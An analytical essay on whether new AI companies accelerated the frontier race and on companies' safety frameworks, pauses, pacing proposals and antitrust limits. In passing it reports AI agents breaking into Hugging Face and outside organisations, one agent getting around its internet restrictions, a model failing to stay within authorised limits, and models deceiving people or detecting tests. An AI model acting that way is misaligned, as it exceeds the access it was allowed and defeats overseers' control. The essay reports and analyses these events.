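In each case where help made a large difference, the helpers already had a skilled team before the emergency, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity would predict. But the teams did not have to be in the lead. Moderna started human trials five weeks before BioNTech but won its first authorisation 16 days after BioNTech did. Oxford's vaccine did not use mRNA, yet it saved millions of lives on the higher estimates.

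Whether being second is enough depends on how the follower's delay compares with the other delays in the response. For most of the open-source flaws, a delay of a few weeks would have mattered little. On 2 November, 31,590 suspected flaws were still waiting for review. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 since the search began, or about 900 a month if they did all of it after the launch in April. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take almost three years. Extra reviewers and paid maintainers would have shortened that time more than getting the model a month earlier.

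The most dangerous flaws are an exception. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. The flaw, which maintainers have since fixed, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. Anthropic's lead mattered most for flaws like this, because when criminals are about to get a similar model, fixing such a flaw a month earlier could prevent a great deal of theft. A leading company would also be hard to replace if a danger spread faster than its competitors could catch up.

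## Whether new AI companies sped up the field

Any help a frontier company gives in an emergency has to outweigh the harm it did by speeding up the race. Court exhibits, leaked memos and interviews show some of what established AI companies did when new ones arrived. It is harder to tell how much sooner powerful systems came as a result.

### OpenAI as an answer to Google

In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to suggest an AI project. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google's DeepMind was then the best-known laboratory working towards human-level AI. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is an early version of the inevitability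 argument.

Other emails from the lawsuit describe competition for staff. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising their pay. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind would beat OpenAI unless OpenAI hired the best people. These emails are good evidence of the founders' fears but only second-hand evidence of DeepMind's actions, and none of them shows that DeepMind's research sped up. DeepMind's Go program had already beaten a professional player two months before OpenAI's launch.

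Microsoft's reaction is better documented. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates about how ambitious OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's own AI group were. Scott had become "very, very worried" after looking into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. A month later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The email, an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google, doesn't prove that OpenAI's existence increased Microsoft's spending. Scott was mainly worried about Google, and Microsoft could have put the money into its own research, although OpenAI had a team that could use it at once.

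### Anthropic and the date of ChatGPT

Anthropic's founders had led much of the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. After they left OpenAI to start Anthropic, two companies had staff who knew from experience how to build such a model.

In The Atlantic in November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks instead of waiting for GPT-4, and ChatGPT appeared on 30 November. The New York Times had already published a similar account, which did not name the rivals but said that OpenAI also wanted user feedback to improve GPT-4. Both accounts rely on unnamed insiders, but they agree that OpenAI hurried because it feared a rival would release a chatbot first.

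Anthropic had not yet released Claude. If the reports are right, OpenAI's staff hearing about the chatbot was enough to make OpenAI hurry. A company can therefore speed up a rival with a model it hasn't released to the public.

The size of this effect depends on what OpenAI would have done without the rumours. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. If OpenAI would have launched its first chatbot with GPT-4 on that date, the rumours brought the product forward by three and a half months. They did not bring forward the technology behind it, because ChatGPT used a model that OpenAI had finished training early in 2022.

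### How Google reacted

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a new company making an older one hurry. In December 2022 The New York Times reported, citing a memo and a recording, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to respond. The following month the newspaper described internal slides about a "Green Lane" that would speed up fairness and ethics reviews of new AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. That same month Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", referring to Google. In April Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, which Pichai said would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

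This is direct evidence against the inevitability argument's premise that rivals would not speed up. It is also evidence that speed came at the expense of review, as many of the race models and Hill and Stein's study of protein structures would predict.

We can only infer what Google would have done without ChatGPT. Google already had capable chatbots but had kept them from the public, and another company might have matched ChatGPT's success a few months later. Established companies also alarm newer ones. Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini 3 did well in late 2025.

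### Putting a number on one company's effect

In a 2023 online discussion, a critic of Anthropic guessed that over about nine months the company's existence had brought transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) three to five months closer. This was mostly because the critic believed OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later without Anthropic, since it had almost no other rival at its level and could have relaxed. The critic also expected the effect to grow, because earlier products attract money, chips and staff sooner.

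A defender of careful AI companies replied that releasing a product some months early is very different from bringing transformative AI forward by as many months. Research would have continued in the meantime, and the main developers already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. If investors were responding to what models could do, GPT-4 would have attracted the money even if ChatGPT had not come first. If they were responding to excitement, the earlier release mattered more. The defender expected the truth to lie between the two, and added that policymakers would have started paying attention later if ChatGPT had come out later.

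The estimate is weak because the critic had no evidence about GPT-4's date and no way to work out how much of a product's early release carries over to later systems. If ChatGPT did come three and a half months early and a tenth of that lead carried over, transformative AI would arrive about ten days sooner. If all of it carried over, the critic's lower figure would be roughly right. Neither participant offered data that could settle this.

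The defender also conceded having worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, but became less worried in 2023 because ChatGPT was already out and there was less harm left to do. That reasoning may justify continuing to run a careful company, but it does not justify having founded one earlier.

A model as capable as GPT-4 would probably have arrived within a year or two of its actual date without Anthropic, and perhaps without OpenAI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, in 2017. In April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Google announced PaLM, a language model trained with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. Chip makers were also improving their processors for many customers besides OpenAI and Anthropic.

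But the flow of capital depended partly on the new companies. Microsoft announced a much larger investment in OpenAI less than two months after ChatGPT's launch. Google had the technology for a public chatbot but chose not to release one until a competitor did. The case that the new companies made little difference is therefore stronger for the existence of large models than for how fast companies released them and spent money on their successors.

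### Seventeen changes of lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year by Epoch AI's count, longer than any model since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead changed 17 times between then and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These figures are for models, so some of the lead changes may be between models from the same company.

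The contest was still close in October, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and Google was nearer the lead than at any time since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Frequent changes in which company has the best model show that the companies are close, but not why they move as fast as they do. Companies that ignored each other could produce the same pattern. Suppose four companies each release a model every 28 weeks, at evenly spaced times, while the best model anyone can build improves steadily as chips get cheaper and researchers publish new methods. Each release would then be the best so far, and the lead would change every seven weeks without any company hurrying. The pattern could look identical if each company instead rushed out a model whenever it lost the lead.

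A change in the overall pace could be more informative. The best score on the index rose by about 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards, according to Aigazine's account of Epoch AI's data. The faster period began shortly after Anthropic ended GPT-4's long lead, as one would expect if a close rival had pushed OpenAI to work harder. But it began more than a year after ChatGPT and three years after Anthropic's founding. It also began around the time reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI linked the acceleration to these models and noted that it may not extend to tasks where correct answers are harder to check. One of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration.

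Models that anyone can download are only a few months behind closed ones, which seems to support the inevitability argument. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier analysis. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

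However, these lags show how quickly others catch up when there is a leader to follow. Followers know that a result is possible, can read what the leader publishes, and can train their own models on the output of the leader's models. Without a leader they might take much longer, so a leader that others match after four months may have brought its capabilities forward by more than four months.

### Why progress got faster

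More computing power is the simplest explanation. Claude Mythos Preview scored unusually well in the spring of 2026, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the cause might be a large increase in training computation that Anthropic could not keep repeating. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but kept the details secret.

New training methods explain part of the earlier acceleration. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's large gains in mathematics and science had mostly not needed larger training runs. Developers had instead improved models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek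 published a comparable one, along with its method, four months later. An advance by one company thus reached the others quickly, whether or not a rival had prompted it.

AI systems may also be speeding up AI research. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, studied this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff surveys. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

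METR based the comparison largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The company's scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from other developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR said this might be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

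METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, then without AI its pace would have been about 1.2 times what it was before.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train finished models, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a model in which

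software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If the effective amount of labour and computing power both double, progress doubles. If AI doubles effective labour but computing power stays the same, progress rises by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the added computing power is counted separately. However, Anthropic may have bought the extra computing power because AI had made it more useful, in which case some of that part should also be attributed to AI.

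Employees' estimates of their productivity are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up overall progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. But faster workers often have to wait for experiments to finish. An earlier forum analysis, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that making engineers 1.6 times as fast would speed up overall progress by only 15–20%.

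Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capability and safety research. That check would have tested a claim central to the company's defence.

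Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company redacted details of what was driving the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and revealing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He is probably right. This bears on the inevitability argument because it means Anthropic knows things that would speed up its rivals, and some of that knowledge will probably reach them anyway.

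These explanations are all compatible with competition. Companies raise money for computing power partly by promising investors that they will stay ahead, and they look for new methods to stay ahead too. If AI now does a large part of the research, the 2023 critic's idea that acceleration compounds is also more plausible than it was then. A new company can also speed up its rivals' research by selling them its models. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that many of Google DeepMind's staff use Anthropic's models.

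### Which safety practices spread

The race to the top would offset some of this acceleration if rivals copied Anthropic's precautions. The precaution they are most likely to have copied is the frontier safety framework, in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will require if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023.

| Company | First framework | Possible prompt besides Anthropic's example |
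|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | The first international AI safety summit, in Britain, the month before |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | A summit in Seoul a few days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | A deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | The same deadline |

No law required frameworks when companies published these first versions, but the dates fit government summits better than pressure from customers or recruits. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did, with no obvious commercial penalty for the delay.

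Advice from METR, an outside group that works with several AI companies, could also make their policies similar, even if the companies pay little attention to each other. The group METR grew out of developed the idea of such policies and advised Anthropic on the first one. METR (2025) reported that it was still helping AI companies with their policies, and that its staff had contributed to shared standards for reporting tests.

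Law now matters more, as California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have rules or codes for frontier developers. METR summarised these for laboratory staff in January 2026. Legislators built partly on what companies were already doing, so Anthropic's example may have had its largest effect through legislation. That would be an achievement, but a different one from making rivals compete on safety.

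Companies have also loosened their frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its stronger level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders, days before it released the first model to which that level applied. Its 2023 policy had allowed it to relax restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. A later version allowed weaker safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The justification was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk, which is a form of the inevitability argument. Such exceptions have spread between companies too. OpenAI adopted a similar one in April 2025, on conditions that included announcing the change publicly.

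Companies can also apply a published framework poorly. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access, and not all of its rivals have given as much.

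Outside testing has spread somewhat. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all given METR access to models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In March 2026 METR published a test of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and it later ran a similar test at OpenAI with Redwood Research. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but its agents had also just broken into Hugging Face, which was a sufficient reason to have its monitoring tested.

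Research methods provide clearer evidence of one company's influence on others because no law requires companies to use them. In October 2023 Anthropic published work using sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating the concepts inside a language model so that researchers can study them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own work with the tool the following summer. Anthropic's example probably influenced them, although an independent group had described a similar method a few weeks before Anthropic.

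A safety method can also make products better. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed how to train a system using people's judgements of its behaviour. They hoped this would help make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, and most of its rivals now use a version of it. The method made chatbots safer, but also useful enough to set off the rush at Google.

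## What happened when AI companies held back

If the inevitability argument is right, rivals will carry on at much the same speed when one company holds back. No frontier company has stopped altogether, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed releases and interrupted training. To learn much from such a delay, an observer would need to know that it was real, what rivals had planned, and whether they heard about the delay in time to change those plans. AI companies seldom publish enough to show any of this.

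### Promises to stop

The oldest promise to hold back is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. With one fewer competitor, the remaining companies would have less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it has a commercial interest in deciding that none is. It has never publicly said that a rival met the condition.

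In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Apart from an exception for extreme emergencies, this promise did not depend on what other companies did.

The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it had a model that needed level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3, because tests suggested the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had by then described level 4 only in outline, without the detailed warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels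 worked.

Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported that month. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

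Many outside observers called this a broken promise. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, argued that AI companies had spent years stalling regulation and so created the race they now say leaves them no choice. Anthropic says it has supported several state laws, so his criticism fits the industry better than it fits Anthropic.

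The new condition is also very hard to meet. The best model usually keeps its lead for only about seven weeks, so a company that will pause alone only when it is well ahead has promised little. If every company adopted the same condition, the companies behind the leader would not pause either. In Anthropic's defence, a promise that a company would break under pressure is worse than none, because governments might rely on it.

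Amodei made a broader promise in November 2026. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say what evidence would change his mind.

### Two models kept from the public

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei said the company worried that a release would "kick off an arms race". After another company released a chatbot, he thought the race had started and Anthropic could release its own. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months, and said it had a clear business cost.

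Anthropic held back only the product and kept training models. Outsiders could see that it wasn't selling a chatbot, but only Anthropic knew how good the model was and when it could have launched. Amodei's estimate is plausible. If Anthropic had released Claude in August 2022, the public would have had it about three months before ChatGPT.

A rival did go ahead when Anthropic held back, as the inevitability argument predicts. But OpenAI reportedly rushed out ChatGPT after hearing rumours of Anthropic's chatbot. If so, it hurried partly because Anthropic was competing, and Anthropic's work on Claude may have offset much of the delay that its restraint gained.

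Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview was more deliberate. The company did not put a model of that class on general release until June 2026, though it kept developing successors. Britain's AISI tested the model, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic's own account of what it could do. But withholding a model from sale protects the public only if the company can also secure it. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an unauthorised group got into the model on the day of the announcement, using a contractor's access to a supplier's system.

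Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model, though the size of that sacrifice is unknown. Amodei says Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that requires a sacrifice, but adds that it sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious.

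OpenAI must have been building GPT-5.5, its nearest equivalent to Anthropic's model, long before Anthropic's announcement, so GPT-5.5 is not evidence of how OpenAI responded to Anthropic's restraint. OpenAI later gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in September. It may have copied Anthropic, but it had also just placed Astra at the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework, which gave it a separate reason to be careful.

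### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

The next pauses followed accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said that for two weeks it had stopped the part that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted.

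Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. At the end of August the company said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic assigned pre-training researchers to build safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping.

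OpenAI went further in September, when it paused all training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to a training run that OpenAI had stopped after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

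On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This was a larger sacrifice than the August pause because OpenAI gave up a planned product, though it could still sell the original Astra.

Rivals kept launching models around the time of OpenAI's pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, after the incident that led to the pause but before the public knew about it. Google announced the first of its Gemini 4 models on 30 September. Neither company could have built a model in so few days, so these releases are not evidence that either sped up to exploit the pause.

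The public knows about these pauses mainly from the companies' own announcements. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, but confirming a pause would require daily records of how the company used its computers. A company can also stop one kind of training and use the same computers for other work.

The pauses are weaker evidence of public spirit than a delay without an accident would be, because a company whose agents have attacked strangers has to fix the problem to protect itself from lawsuits and angry customers. But the pauses show that a frontier company can interrupt training at short notice and stay at the frontier. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic did worse than OpenAI commercially in the third quarter, although OpenAI had the more serious accident. Both companies paused some work that quarter, so the comparison can't isolate the commercial effect of a pause.

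### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Anthropic wanted to improve the new model's security and alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Freedom Bunker reported that the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

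Anthropic kept selling its existing models and doing research. At the doubled pace METR estimated, a company that works for 46 weeks and then does nothing for six still makes 92 weeks' worth of progress in a year. Only insiders know whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November. The outside evaluators it has begun to work with could check this, if they can see its schedules and publish what they find.

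Amodei also introduced a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, but safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and to give people time to study each model before it is used to develop the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

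The mathematician Olle Häggström considers both periods far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. He assumed no progress during the waits, which is generous to Anthropic because its researchers can keep using the previous model.

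The real delay depends on how much better the new model is at research. If it made research 20% faster than the old model did, 14 days of work would take just under 12, so a 14-day wait would delay research by about two days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 10 to 15. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would delay it by seven days. A waiting period therefore slows development most when each model is a large advance on the last, which is also when people most need time to study the new model. But at the length Anthropic chose, the effect is small, and Amodei called the wait a first small step and an experiment.

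Häggström also objects that Amodei will not commit to the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. He supports "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), a position the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against. Gan's model gives Häggström some support, because in it the risk falls when one company nearly stops, even though its rivals finish only slightly later. No leading company has tried stopping, so it is unknown whether doing so would also raise awareness enough to change the law.

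### How investors and Google responded

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, closing at $106.45. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at the close of trading that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Amodei said, so the rise is not clear evidence that investors reward restraint.

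*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares were up about 8% in early trading. Index funds usually buy near the close, so their own purchases probably explain little of this early rise. But other traders may have bought early in the hope of selling to the funds, and the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, so some recovery was possible anyway. The safest conclusion is that a six-week delay did not frighten investors. In September, by contrast, AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him.

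Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding ability. It built Neon before Anthropic's delay was widely known and released it 12 days before Amodei's announcement. The release shows that a rival did not wait for Anthropic, as we would expect if the inevitability argument were right. It can't show that Google sped up because Anthropic had slowed down, or that Google would have ignored a longer delay announced in advance.

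### What a longer pause would cost

Anthropic's draft prospectus best explains why the company prefers short delays. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), Anthropic told investors in the draft that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue. It also said that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier.

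Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic could therefore delay a model for six weeks and still have fairly new ones to sell. If it released nothing for a year, all its models would be more than six months old, and models that old now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue. Customers might keep using older models for longer if nobody offered anything better, but that would happen only if Anthropic's rivals also stopped releasing models.

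Anthropic's customers can also leave easily. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long-term contract, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, whether or not it has a new model to sell. These commitments make it more expensive for the company to hold back in the future.

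Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals that do not adopt similar ones. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that the company also said the rest of the industry might not adopt such measures, leaving dangers that its own precautions could not remove. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to test and safeguard them properly.

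Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so they list what could happen rather than what the company expects. Still, the warnings fit Anthropic's behavior. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry does. The six-week delay, a month after he wrote that, is a small exception.

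Wang and Soni also report that, by Anthropic's own figure, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. If that week was typical, the company could do much more safety work without a pause by moving computing power from capability research to safety research. That would slow its capability research, as a pause would, but would leave it with its existing products and customers.

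### From one company's restraint to a common rule

Since a company loses so much by pausing alone for long, both leading companies have asked for a rule that would bind everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing down. Anthropic said it would pause if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. This offer requires nothing of Anthropic until others accept it, but it does answer the inevitability argument, because a company can't say that its competitors would take its place if they have stopped too.

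In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. The accidents that summer had prompted the letter, and they explain the August pauses at least as well as the letter does, though some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter.

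In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explained why he now wanted to slow down after rejecting the idea in 2023. He argued that earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so extra time would have achieved little. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, and researchers can learn a great deal by studying them. He also cited AI's growing role in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. His argument implies that companies should build models up to a certain level and then slow down. This works only if they can still slow down at that point, with larger investments to protect and more rivals close behind.

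Dario Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Next, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

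Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic said in the announcement that its call for pacing applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon. This limit fits the essay's concern about self-improvement, but it also allows each company to keep releasing models until someone decides that models with that ability have arrived.

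A common rule therefore needs to define when companies must slow down. Pachocki has favoured capability thresholds, and Amodei's second essay includes a version of them. These would bar anyone from training or releasing a model beyond a certain level of ability without better safety and security. Thresholds fit the danger more closely than a fixed waiting period because they would delay only dangerous models, which might be held back for years. But they depend on tests, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models may detect when they are being tested, which limits what the company can learn about their safety. A waiting period is cruder but easier to enforce, because inspectors need only check dates and how a company used its model.

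On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but none of these measures limits the speed of AI development. Days before the signing, Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Outside auditors could still make a later speed limit easier to enforce, because companies would already be used to letting them in.

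### Antitrust law and China

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of cooperation would be "legally challenging" without government support. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks much like a cartel's agreement to restrict supply.

AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down for safety's sake would risk losing an antitrust case, as two older cases show. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed not to conspire in this way. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings,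 but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful.

Courts might treat a narrow agreement on testing standards more leniently than a limit on how fast companies can develop models. Congress could exempt cooperation on AI safety from antitrust law or impose the limit itself. Companies may lawfully lobby together for either law, as their employees did in the July letter, and any company may slow down alone. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it could itself raise antitrust problems. Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to a private agreement, but it doesn't excuse a company for opposing legislation or never saying what limit it would accept.

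China is harder to deal with because American law cannot bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are six to 12 months ahead at most, and says an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a delay that long would erase the lead, so by his figures the United States would also have to slow China down or reach an agreement with it.

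According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, an Anthropic co-founder supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and better protecting models against theft and unauthorised copying. He also welcomed an agreement between the American and Chinese governments on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so a slower American frontier might slow them too. If the American lead were nine months and American progress stopped, Chinese developers would catch up in nine months at their current pace, or in 18 months if losing American examples halved that pace. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. Strict export controls could also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

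### Whether the leaders want rules for their own benefit

Critics suspect that Anthropic's warnings are good for business. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic's June report came days after the company had confidentially filed for a share sale. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that researchers' public warnings had shocked her, but that some of them might be marketing as OpenAI and Anthropic neared stock market listings.

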